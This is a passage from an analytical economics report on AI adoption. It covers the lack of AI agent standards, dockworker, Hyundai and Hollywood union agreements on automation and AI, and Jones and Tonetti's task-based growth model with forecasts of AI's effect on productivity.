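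The lack of a container standard gave shipping lines a reason to delay buying equipment. The lack of AI standards has instead delayed the law, and companies may deploy the systems in the meantime. Some cautious companies may still hold back because they do not know what they will have to prove in 2027, but the postponement gives them less reason to wait.

The United States has relied on voluntary standards. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, started an initiative on agent standards that covers security, identity and support for open protocols. NIST also asked for comments on how companies should identify agents and authorize what they do. Private protocols are weakest on identification and authorization, and a government body can probably help most there, since a company is unlikely to let a competitor decide whose agents count as trustworthy.

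### Has anyone had to wait?

Nobody appears to have measured how much the lack of standards has reduced AI deployment. MCP downloads grew about fourfold in the first seven months of 2026, so a large general delay is unlikely. Engineers spend time on permissions because standards are missing, and a count of product launches would not capture that time.

The clearest cases of waiting are companies that would not adopt MCP until their IT departments could control which servers employees connected to. Jaiswal describes the new approval extension as a direct response to these companies. It became official 20 months after Anthropic published the protocol, so the lack of it may have delayed them by more than a year, while less cautious companies adopted MCP without it.

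## What are unions and employers agreeing about AI and robots now?

A union contract can determine whether an employer may use an AI system at all. The two American dock unions that reached agreements on containers in 1960 have since agreed to very different terms on robots and AI. Carmakers, film studios and banks have also signed agreements with unions, but most of these are weaker than the headlines suggest.

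### The Atlantic and Gulf docks

On October 1, 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association shut the container ports from Massachusetts to Texas. It was the union's first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The strike lasted three days. On October 3, the union and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), agreed on wages and extended the old contract to January 15, 2025, to allow time to negotiate everything else.

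Talks broke off over automation in November. President-elect Trump publicly took the union's side, and the union and employers reached a deal in January, shortly before the deadline. Nearly 99% of voting union members approved it, as Wiseman (2025) reported in *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike*.

USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* is public and runs to September 30, 2030. The top hourly wage rises in six steps from $39 to $63, an increase of 62%, or about 8.3% a year. New workers start at $27 or $30 and reach the top rate after four qualifying years.

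The union's president, Harold Daggett, put the cost to employers at $35 billion, up from $18 billion for the 2018 contract, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. Higher wages seem to explain only part of that $17 billion increase. The top rate averages $54.83 over the six years, $15.83 above the old one. If the 25,000 members who handle containers each worked 2,000 hours a year at the top rate, the raise would total about $4.8 billion. Overtime, benefits and royalties would have to explain most of the other $12 billion, so Daggett's estimate probably reflects how the union sold the deal more than what it cost.

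The contract bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". The ban predates the strike, since the union was already getting that definition into the 2018 contract, as FreightWaves reported at the time. It does not cover a crane that stacks boxes by itself and needs a person only to set them down on a truck, because a person is still involved. A separate clause forbids remote operation of ship-to-shore cranes, the large ones that unload vessels.

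Most of the dispute was about yard cranes, which stack containers behind the dock. At a terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, these cranes do part of each movement on their own and a worker finishes it by video, so one worker can look after several cranes. Under the new contract, an employer that installs these cranes must assign at least one operator to each crane whenever trucks and ships are being served at the same time. If only a ship is working, the port negotiates the number locally. The operator may sit in an office but must control the crane's movements when it serves a ship or a truck.

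Existing cranes keep their current staffing, although Labor Notes, writing before the text was public, expected each of them to gain a job too. At the Port of Virginia, Labor Notes counted 116 semi-automated cranes in place and 36 on the way, and the new rule covers only the 36.

Suppose one worker could otherwise have run four cranes, and the port serves trucks and ships together for 4,000 hours a year (both figures are invented). Under the rule, the 36 new cranes need 36 operators instead of nine, and at the current top wage of $54 an hour the extra 27 cost roughly $5.8 million a year. The cranes still let the port pack more boxes onto the same land. In USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), the employers called denser terminals the only way for most Atlantic and Gulf ports to grow, because they have little new land. A port short of space therefore still has a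 reason to buy the cranes, even though the staffing rule takes away much of the saving in wages.

### Who has the last word on a new machine

An employer that wants other new technology has to write to the union before buying it. In the contract's form letter, the terminal must certify that it has not bought anything yet, describe the effects on safety, productivity and capacity, and propose staffing for the new equipment.

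The terminal and the local union then have 120 days to negotiate, including a trial of about 30 days. If they fail, a joint committee with three members from each side has 30 days to settle the dispute. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the hearing's end. Resolving a complete deadlock should therefore take about 210 days plus the hearing. Approval covers only one terminal, so a company must repeat the process for each of its terminals.

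The contract lets the employer introduce new technology once the two sides agree on staffing and protections or once the procedure is complete, and the arbitrator's decision binds both. Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, described stronger terms to members, saying that new technology would need mutual consent and would not reduce staffing or hours. The union can delay a machine by most of a year and influence how many people work with it, but it can't veto a machine that the contract doesn't already ban.

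The timing probably suits both sides. An employer that has already paid for a crane is in a weak bargaining position, and the ban on buying first keeps the union from exploiting that. But employers can't order equipment until staffing is settled, which delays delivery by the same seven months or more.

The union can enforce the rules. It may call for an outside audit of any approved technology, and a terminal that has broken the rules pays $10,000 a day into the workers' royalty fund. A full year of fines would total $3.65 million, which a large terminal could afford. The next clause is more serious because it lets the union withhold labor if the terminal refuses to admit the violation.

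Under the contract, employers "shall not use automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" to perform clerical functions. These include checking containers on and off ships, planning where each goes on board, keeping time sheets and working out storage charges. Clerks must also confirm every truck at the gate by eye and in real time, not from a recording.

The next sentence of the contract makes the ban's scope less clear. It refers to the joint committee any technology that affects clerks' jobs, such as software that reads container numbers from camera images, but the committee would have nothing to decide if all such technology were banned. Arbitrators will presumably have to determine where scanning ends and clerical work begins. The ban still looks effective until 2030 for AI that plans a ship's loading, although current models could clearly do much of that work.

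Employers also still pay royalties on containers. The 1960 arbitration award that set the first royalty remains in the contract as an appendix. There are now five royalties and a small charge for packing stations, which add up to $5.60 a ton. On a container holding 15 tons, that is $84, compared with at most $15 in 1960. Consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since then, so the charge is worth roughly half the 1960 maximum. Employers had been keeping half the royalties above a tonnage limit, but the new contract ends that, so workers' payments now rise with traffic.

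Wiseman quotes a consultant who thought the contract opened the door "a little more" to automation. That seems true of yard cranes but not of clerical AI.

### The Pacific docks allowed robots in 2008

The Pacific union, by contrast, has accepted automation. It agreed to digital technology after an 11-day shutdown of the ports in 2002, and in 2008 it agreed that employers could build "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals". The summary of the contract by PMA, the employers' association, quotes a clause that says such terminals necessarily displace longshore work and workers. In return, the union got the work of maintaining and repairing the robots, and registered workers who can't find full-time work get a guaranteed weekly income, which *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022) describes as up to 40 hours' pay a week until retirement.

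Pacific coast employers have been slow to use their right to automate. By 2022, 14 years after they won it, two of the 13 container terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach were running with automation. One had spent $1.4 billion and the other $700 million. Two more were testing or planning automation. Nacht and Henry write that full automation can take 15 years or more to pay off. On the Atlantic coast, where the contract forbids full automation, three terminals were semi-automated at the time, two in Norfolk and one in New York harbor. Their machines can do less without people than those on the Pacific coast.

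GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US government's audit office, found that all ten of the largest American container ports use some automation, and that operators weigh labor agreements alongside costs, profitability and other priorities. A union contract can stop a terminal from automating, but removing that obstacle does not by itself make the investment attractive.

The two sides have each paid for research on whether the robots cost jobs.

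| Study | Who paid | Main finding on work |
|---|---|---|
| Nacht and Henry | Employers | Paid hours rose 31.5% at the two automated terminals from 2015 to 2021, and 13.9% at the others |
| Flaming and Burns (2022), in *Someone Else’s Ocean* | The Pacific union | Automation eliminated 572 full-time-equivalent jobs a year in 2020 and 2021 |

Both can be true, because Nacht and Henry also report that the two terminals more than doubled the containers they handled. If hours rose 31.5% while boxes doubled, each box took about a third less labor. The terminals used more labor than before but less than they would have needed with ordinary equipment, and each study used the comparison that suited its sponsor. The 572 jobs are equivalent to about 6% of the 19.5 million hours a year that Flaming and Burns give for both ports. Nacht and Henry's count leaves out mechanics, whose work the union had bargained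 for, so it may understate the hours that automation added.

Neither comparison shows where the extra containers came from, which matters more. Some probably came from neighboring terminals, whose workers would then have lost the hours that workers at the automated terminals gained. Others came from the pandemic import boom. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says that growth or decline in trade may affect jobs more than automation does.

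The studies also conflict on whether the robots work well. Nacht and Henry found 44% more containers per acre at the automated terminals. Flaming and Burns cite international studies in which automated ports are 7% to 15% less productive than ordinary ones. A third study, paid for by California's workforce board and summarized in UCLA Labor Center's *New Study Examines Automation’s Potential Impact on the San Pedro Bay Port*, found no clear evidence that automation is more productive, safer or cheaper. It relied on a review of published work and interviews with ten people from the industry, so it isn't conclusive, but it helps explain why employers with permission to automate mostly haven't.

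### Hyundai: "not one robot"

The largest dispute over robots in 2026 took place at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's biggest carmaker. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and plans to use Atlas on production lines.

On January 22, Hyundai Motor's union said it would not accept a single Atlas robot in the plants without a labor-management agreement, as 김 (2026) reported in *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동…“노사 합의 없인 1대도 안돼*. In the annual pay talks, which opened on May 6, it demanded "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and a bonus equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit.

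More than 86% of the Hyundai Motor union's roughly 40,000 members voted on June 24 to authorize a strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) gives 92% and describes the demand as a veto over robots. The percentages probably differ because one counts all members and the other only those who voted.

The dispute over robots seems to have eased before the dispute over pay. 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that by July 6 Hyundai and its union were close to a special accord under which the company would consult the union on AI, batteries and the running of its electric-car plants. Two days later they agreed to commission a study of replacing hourly pay, which Hyundai has used for about 60 years, with a full monthly salary. 황's *현대차 노사, '시급제→월급제' 임금체계 개편 검토* (2026) links the idea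 to the worry that robots will cut working hours. When a robot takes over part of a shift, an hourly worker loses pay but a salaried worker does not. In Lee's *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (2026), experts say the new system should not protect income at the expense of productivity.

The dispute went on for seven more weeks. The union held partial strikes in July and August and a full-day strike on August 21, its first in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) counts 60 hours of strikes, which stopped the lines for about 120 hours because the plants run two shifts. Industry sources estimated the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales, around $1.7 billion. Hyundai's figure was "more than 1 trillion won", according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026),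 and neither side has explained the gap.

The main obstacle in the talks was a demand to raise regular bonuses (최, 2026, *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원*), and the two sides postponed that demand to 2027. Robots were also a grievance, but the dispute was mostly about money, so not all of the 55,200 lost vehicles should be attributed to resistance to robots.

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on August 25, 111 days after talks opened, and the union scheduled a members' vote for August 31. The deal raises base pay by 100,000 won (about $72) a month and gives workers 15 shares and a bonus of 400% of monthly pay plus 12.7 million won. Hyundai agreed to drop ten damages and asset-seizure cases it had brought over union activity.

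### What the union won on robots

Hyundai and the union agreed that AI and robotics are essential to the company's future. The company promised to share information about new projects as they proceed, and it agreed to hire 200 production workers in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. Both sides promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry.

Nothing in the announced terms of the July accord lets the union block a robot once the company has told it about one. In January the union had demanded that its agreement (*hapui* in Korean) be required before any robot came in, but 이데일리 described the July accord with the word *hyeopui*, which means consultation.

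권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, report an interpretation of the deal in which the union made concessions on the pace of change in return for job security. The 500 hires are weak evidence for this, because they equal about 1.25% of the union's membership, while the group has announced a plan for 25,000 Atlas robots. *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용···노사 잠정 합의* (이, 2026) reports that the hires are meant to cover retirements and staff a new plant, and that the union had long been asking for them. Hyundai might well have hired these people without any plans for robots. The study of monthly pay could be worth more to the workers than the hires if it leads to a salary that robots can't reduce.

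Hyundai's sister company Kia reached its own deal on the same day. It includes a separate accord on job security, in which the two sides promise to respond together to industrial change (홍, 2026, *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*). This accord, too, gives the union no power to refuse changes.

Hyundai plans to use Atlas first at its plant in the US state of Georgia, from 2028, and then in its other factories. The Korean union does not represent the Georgia workers and has no contract there, so even a complete veto in Korea would not delay the first robots. Containers moved from Tilbury to Felixstowe through the same kind of bypass. Starting in Georgia also changes the later bargaining in Korea. If the robots work well there, Hyundai will come to the Korean plants with a tested machine and known costs, and a union that refuses it will risk losing new models to Georgia. If they work badly, the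 union will have lost nothing by waiting.

Hyundai may have chosen Georgia for reasons other than avoiding the union. The plant is new and has fewer old production lines to work around, and American tariffs give Hyundai a reason to expand there. The effect on the union's position is the same whatever the motive. The next full contract talks are due in 2027, so the union has one more chance to ask for a right of consent before the first Atlas starts work.

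### Film, games, banks and software

Office and creative workers have negotiated over AI since 2023, when American film and television writers struck for 148 days and actors for 118. AI was a major issue in both strikes, and the three-year agreements reached that year became the model for many later demands.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement permits the use of AI, but AI cannot count as a writer and AI-generated text cannot count as source material. The second limit protects pay, because a writer who adapts an existing story earns less than one who writes an original script. Without it, a studio could generate a rough story and hire a writer to adapt it at the lower rate. A studio must tell writers if it gives them AI-generated material. It can't require them to use AI, and they can use it only if the studio agrees.

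The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, concentrated on digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's face, body or voice. A studio must get the performer's consent and give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the copy. If it makes a replica during a production and uses it in place of shooting days, it pays the actor for the days the work would have taken, so it can save only on other expenses such as crew, sets and travel. If a studio uses AI to generate a wholly invented character to do an actor's job, it must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Neither 2023 agreement settled whether studios may train AI on members' past work, or what they would owe for it.

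Video-game performers struck for most of a year before reaching similar terms in 2025. They also won the right to suspend, during a strike, their consent to the generation of new material from their replicas. Without that right, employers could keep using the replicas in place of striking performers, and the union would lose the leverage it needs to win its other terms.

Elsewhere, agreements mostly require employers to share information. Spain's national bank agreement of 2021 requires banks to tell workers' representatives when AI makes personnel decisions without human involvement, including what data and logic the system uses and how the bank evaluates the results. Employees who disagree with such a decision can ask for a person to step in. The agreement doesn't restrict a bank's use of AI to serve customers or process loans, where most of the jobs are. ZeniMax, a Microsoft game company,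 promised to notify the Communications Workers of America when AI may affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if the union asks.

### Six kinds of term

These agreements combine six kinds of promise, which would delay AI to very different degrees.

| Kind of term | Examples | What it can delay |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Atlantic docks: full automation, remote ship cranes, AI for clerical work | Adoption, until the contract ends |
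| Consent | Actors: digital replicas. Atlantic docks: other new technology, though an arbitrator can override the union | Adoption, by months, or for good if an individual actor says no |
| Notice | Hyundai; Spanish banks; ZeniMax | Very little |
| Staffing minimums | Atlantic docks: one operator per new yard crane. Pacific docks: robot maintenance | Savings in wages |
| Pay guarantees | Pacific docks: up to 40 hours a week. Actors: pay for the days a replica replaces | Savings in wages |
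| Shares of the gain | Atlantic docks: royalties of $5.60 a ton | Little, unless the charge is large |

Only the first two can keep a machine out. Notice terms are the easiest to win, because they cost an employer almost nothing. They may still matter, since a union that learns about a project early can strike or bargain before the employer spends the money.

Staffing minimums and pay guarantees, like the dock settlements of the 1960s, mostly delay the labor savings from a machine rather than its adoption. These terms may slow the adoption of office AI more than they slowed automation on the docks, because a customer-service chatbot saves mainly wages, while containers also saved ship time and yard cranes save land. An employer that has to keep paying the same staff has much less reason to buy a chatbot.

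### How much of AI's use can bargaining reach?

Contract terms on AI and robots matter only where a union has a contract. The table gives the approximate share of employees with pay or conditions set by a collective agreement, from OECD and national statistics for various years between 2018 and 2024.

| Country | Employees under a collective agreement |
|---|---|
| Italy, France | Nearly all |
| Sweden | Almost 90% |
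| Spain | About 80% |
| Germany | About half |
| United Kingdom | About 40% |
| Japan, South Korea | 15% to 17% |
| United States | About 11% |

The high figures for bargaining coverage overstate what unions can do about AI. In France and Italy, sector agreements extend to firms whose workers never joined a union, and most of these agreements set minimum pay and hours and barely cover technology. Hyundai's union is one of the strongest in the world, although few South Korean workers have a union.

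American unions are weakest where people use AI most. In 2024, about 32% of public employees and 6% of private employees belonged to a union. In finance and in professional and technical services, which include most software consulting, the rate was between 1% and 2%. The well-known agreements on AI and automation, those of the Atlantic dockworkers, the Writers Guild and SAG-AFTRA, together cover about 200,000 people, or one in 800 workers in the United States.

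Even if every union contract had a clause on AI, most American AI use would be unaffected. Unions represent 11% of workers overall, and no plausible split of AI use across industries would put their share of it far above that. With an invented split, if half of AI use happened in industries where unions represent 2% of workers and half in the rest of the economy, where they represent 12%, workers represented by unions would account for 7% of it. Contracts also bind employers, not employees, so they do little about workers who use chatbots on their own initiative.

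In Germany, workers also have a say through works councils, which represent roughly two in five private-sector employees. The councils have a legal right to decide jointly with the employer on technology that can monitor staff, which includes a good deal of office AI. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides, much as the arbitrator does on the Atlantic docks. Since 2021 the councils have also been able to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. The European Union's AI Act will require employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system on them, although negotiators have agreed to postpone this duty and some others.

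Unions are better placed to affect the use of robots than of software. Car plants, ports and warehouses have more union members than software firms do, and a union can see a humanoid robot arrive. But employers can get around unions. Hyundai can start using its robots in Georgia, and office work is even easier to move, because an employer can buy it as a service from a firm with no union. In most software and finance jobs, at least in the United States, employers can bring in AI without anyone's agreement.

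## How much can unautomated steps limit growth from AI?

An employer that can adopt AI without anyone's agreement still has to get the rest of the work done. Programmers with AI coding tools wrote far more code, but their releases rose by only about 30%. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American data going back to 1950 to examine whether a whole economy would run into the same limit. In their slow scenario, average income in 2060 is only about 15% above the old trend. In their fast one, it is more than 20 times the trend by about 2050. The difference comes from a few numbers that nobody has measured well.

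### The model

Output Y depends on many tasks, and the economy needs all of them:

Y = Z × [Σ α_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y_i is how much of task i gets done, α_i is the task's weight, and Z covers everything else that affects productivity. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. With σ at 0.3, if writing code becomes 10% cheaper relative to reviewing it, firms buy only about 3% more code per review and spend most of the saving on other things.

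Workers or machines can do each task:

Y_i = ψ_k × K_i + ψ_ℓ × L_i

K_i and L_i are the machines and workers assigned to the task, and the two ψ terms are their productivity at it. A firm automates a task once machines can do it more cheaply than workers. Machines can fully replace workers within a task, but doing more of one task cannot make up for doing too little of another.

Now suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so an infinite Y_i adds zero to the sum in brackets. In a competitive market each task's part of that sum equals its share of costs, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old size. Raising it to the outer power gives

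new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

If productivity becomes infinite in tasks that make up half of costs, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, output rises by a factor of 2^0.43, or about 1.35.

### What elasticity, and who can move?

Nobody has measured σ directly. Economists have measured how readily firms swap workers for machines, and that elasticity should be higher than σ because it includes the option of automating more tasks. It averages 0.3 in one review of those studies, and newer estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for σ. They also cite computers, whose share of American business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% even as they became vastly cheaper. If cheap computing could easily replace other tasks, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it.

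Jones seems to have used a lower σ since then. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones writes in a later essay that automating 50% of inputs would raise GDP by 19%, which the formula gives only if σ is 0.2. The blogger is managing editor of the journal that published the essay.

The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which assumes that the workers and machines released by automation do nothing useful afterward. If they all moved to the remaining tasks instead, and did them as well as the workers and machines already there, the remaining tasks would have 1/(1 − s) times as many workers and machines, and the exponent would rise from σ/(1−σ) to 1/(1−σ).

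| Share of costs made infinitely productive | Nobody moves, σ = 0.2 | Nobody moves, σ = 0.3 | Nobody moves, σ = 0.5 | Everybody moves, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 10% | 25% | 38% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 169% |

When AI automates half of costs, output depends more on whether people can move to the remaining work than on which σ in the table is right. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". With σ at 0.3, automating 90% of the whole economy would multiply output by about 27 if people could move freely and by 2.7 if they couldn't move at all. The actual gain has to be somewhere between, since lawyers can spend the saved hours on strategy only if clients want more of it, and few lawyers have the skills to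 switch to work like rewiring houses.

Jones and Tonetti's 18% gain from automating all cognitive work, which they estimate is a third of GDP, comes from an introductory version of their model in which labor does not move between tasks. Their simulations of the future let labor concentrate on the shrinking set of tasks that still need people, so the 18% figure is not a forecast.

### The same sum for cargo handling

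Port costs were 49% of the total cost of shipping the medicine from Chicago to Nancy. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives a 33% increase in the amount shipped if cargo handling had been free and the ships, trucks and crews had stayed the same. The increase would have been 162% if everyone who handled cargo had moved to the other steps of the journey.

But 0.3 is probably too high for freight. Every ton needs one loading and one voyage, and extra loading can't replace a voyage, so σ is close to zero. With σ at zero, freight doesn't increase if resources can't move from loading to voyages, because the ships were already carrying what they could. If resources can move, the same money ships 1/0.51 times as much, or 96% more.

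The second answer is better because faster cargo handling freed ships to sail more often. A breakbulk ship spent about as much time in port as at sea, so a ship that hardly stopped could make nearly twice as many voyages. Automating cargo handling therefore raised the output of the next step, sailing, which the formula without movement rules out.

### Where past growth came from

To fit the model to history, Jones and Tonetti split up the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. They show that

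productivity growth = (people's improvement + everything else) + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 0.35. Finding the other terms required knowing how fast firms automated tasks, which no statistics record. ChatGPT's Deep Research tool was therefore used to list essential tasks and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. By this count, machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

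In the model, automation raises output per worker by concentrating workers on fewer tasks. This effect is 1.7% ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year, slightly more than the 2.3% growth in labor's productivity in the data, which leaves −0.1% for people getting better at their tasks and everything else combined. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to account for the total.

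Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, at least 87% of the productivity growth that followed would not have happened. When machines improve only at a fixed set of tasks, the tasks they don't do soon limit growth.

The result is sensitive to both assumptions. With σ at 0.1 the lost share falls to 57%, and with σ at 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have shrunk. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Their lead was surely larger than that, so the halved rate is probably too low, but the result still depends heavily on one chatbot's judgment. The paper itself calls the measurement "heroic". An earlier draft, whose abstract is in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), put the machines' lead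 at 5 points or more.

### The slow case and the fast case

To study future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on finding ideas, which improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which pays for more research. Automation therefore leads to more automation, while the remaining human tasks slow this process.

In the slow case, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950. In the fast case, machines in every industry improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The newest numbers are in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a talk given on May 1, five weeks after the latest full draft available. The figures below compare income per person with a continued 2% trend.

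| | Slow case, March | Slow case, May | Fast case, March | Fast case, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1.03 times trend | 1.04 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Later | 1.13 in 2060 | 1.15 in 2060 | 7.4 in 2050 | 23.5 in 2050 |

In the slow case, growth rises slowly from 2% a year to about 3% late in the century. In the fast case, it reaches 13% in 2040, compared with 9.6% for that year in the March draft. The slow case hardly changed between the two versions, but income in 2050 in the fast case tripled. Small changes in the inputs compound quickly once growth leads to faster growth, so the overall shape of the fast case is much more useful than its exact figures.

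The simulation's dates are also already wrong. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%, so by 2026 Americans should have been about a fifth richer than the trend, and they were not. If fast growth does come, it will start later than the simulation assumes.

Growth in the very long run depends on whether some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls toward 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If none do, growth explodes, and in the March draft's fast case income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means the model no longer describes anything real. In the slow case, the two paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so whether some tasks always need people does not affect growth in 2050. According to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a February seminar by the two economists, the delay may give people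 time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI.

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) admitted to a bias toward the pessimistic view but found the case for profound change over 25 years persuasive. Jones and Tonetti describe their two cases as extremes and say reality is likely to be a mix.

### A shorter and faster forecast by the same economist

Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a September paper from the Anthropic Institute that runs only to 2030. Its model sets σ at 0.5 and lets workers and capital move, but not freely. Displaced office workers have to search for jobs in other occupations, where employers are slower to hire them.

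In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, at less than half the old cost. GDP is then 32% higher than it would have been without AI and growing at 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Cognitive wages are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in all other occupations, including electrical work and care work, are 34% higher because those occupations now limit how much the economy can produce.

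The work that AI takes over in this scenario accounts for about 18% of the economy's costs. With σ at 0.5, the formula implies that making that work infinitely productive would add 22% to output if nobody moved and 49% if everyone moved freely. The 32% lies between these figures even though the scenario's AI is far from infinitely productive. This is partly because investors also supply more capital. So growth can be fast even in the weak-link model, at 15% a year if AI takes over enough tasks soon enough.

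Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds 1.6% to GDP by 2030. They leave out robots, and they include feedback from AI research to better AI only through their initial assumptions about AI's abilities.

### Is the past too slow a guide?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a growth economist could have written the model ten years ago. The model is fitted to decades of data and takes little account of what AI has done in the last few years. Coey lists several things AI might change, such as how easily researchers find ideas and how much better people get at their own tasks, but does not calculate their effects.

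The effects can be estimated roughly, since whether growth eventually explodes depends on one number in the paper:

Φ = [λ / (1 − φ)] × [θ_ℓ + θ_k × s_K / (1 − s_K)]

Here λ measures how much extra research spending adds to the flow of ideas, and φ measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier (above zero) or harder (below zero). θ_ℓ and θ_k are the percentages by which people and machines improve when the stock of ideas grows 1%. s_K is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. If Φ is below 1, growth levels off. If it is above 1, growth keeps accelerating. By a rule of thumb in the paper's appendix, the explosion is then 1 / [(Φ − 1) × current growth] years away.

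The slow case has λ = 1, φ = −2, θ_ℓ = 0.5 and θ_k = 4.13, which gives Φ = 0.95. The table changes one thing at a time. The sizes of the first three changes are invented. Every row except the last starts from 2% growth.

| Objection | Change | Φ | Years to explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks substitute more easily than assumed | σ from 0.3 to 0.5, fitted to the same history | 1.3 | about 170 |
| AI makes people better at the tasks they keep | θ_ℓ from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.3 | about 180 |
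| AI makes ideas easier to find | φ from −2 to −1 | 1.4 | about 120 |
| Machines everywhere improve like computers | θ_k from 4.13 to 9.96 | 2.1 | about 23 |

The rule of thumb gives dates that are too early. In the full simulation, the explosion for the last row of the table is about 40 years away. So each of the first three objections alone changes whether growth explodes, but leaves the explosion more than a century away. Making ideas easier to find and people better at their tasks, both by the amounts in the table, together brings it to about 54 years away.

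Coey's objection about directed research is harder to put into this formula. In the model, a new idea helps machines at every task according to a fixed pattern, while real companies would direct their research at whatever is holding them back. Their incentive to do so grows as other tasks become cheap. If the unautomated tasks are two thirds of costs, making them 10% more productive adds roughly 6.7% to output. Once everything else is free, they are all the costs, and the same improvement adds 10%. With directed research, the last tasks would be automated faster than in either case, by an amount nobody has estimated.

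### Robots by 2030

The blog Bayesian Investor predicts faster automation than Jones does. Its author expects general-purpose robots that work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. If machines can do all the human tasks that growth needs, no human weak links are left and σ stops mattering. This holds in the model, because the gain grows without limit as s approaches 100%, whatever σ is.

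By Jones and Tonetti's count, people still did about 19% of tasks in 2023. At the historical rate, with 1.7% of the remaining tasks automated each year, that share would take about 170 years to fall to 1%. At the computer industry's rate of 4.2%, it would take 70 years. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI automates very roughly 8% of the remaining tasks each year. Reaching 1% by 2030 would require automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year, some 20 times the historical rate.

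Bayesian Investor argues that AI broke the old trend about a decade ago, when systems began to carry what they learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would hardly show it. The point about the data is fair. AI has matched or beaten people on many cognitive tests, and there is no reason for software to follow the automation rate of 20th-century factories. The argument is weaker for physical work, where the posted evidence is mostly demonstrations of dexterity. Jones responds that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US Defense Department's 2005 race for driverless vehicles. But those cars began with a much narrower kind of AI, so 20 years is probably a rough upper limit for the next such task.

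### Steps that disappear

The container eliminated most of the work of packing cartons into a hold, rather than making dockworkers faster at it. Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks that people have always done, and each new technology is a new way of doing one of them. For example, farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox, then with a satellite-guided tractor.

The formula can handle a step that vanishes, because dropping a task from the sum has the same effect as making it infinitely productive. Dropping the step changes s, the share of costs that AI removes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why s might jump. AI can take over a run of consecutive steps, called a chain, and a firm may then give it a step that a person would do better, because handing the work back and forth also costs money. Gains from better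 AI can therefore come in jumps.

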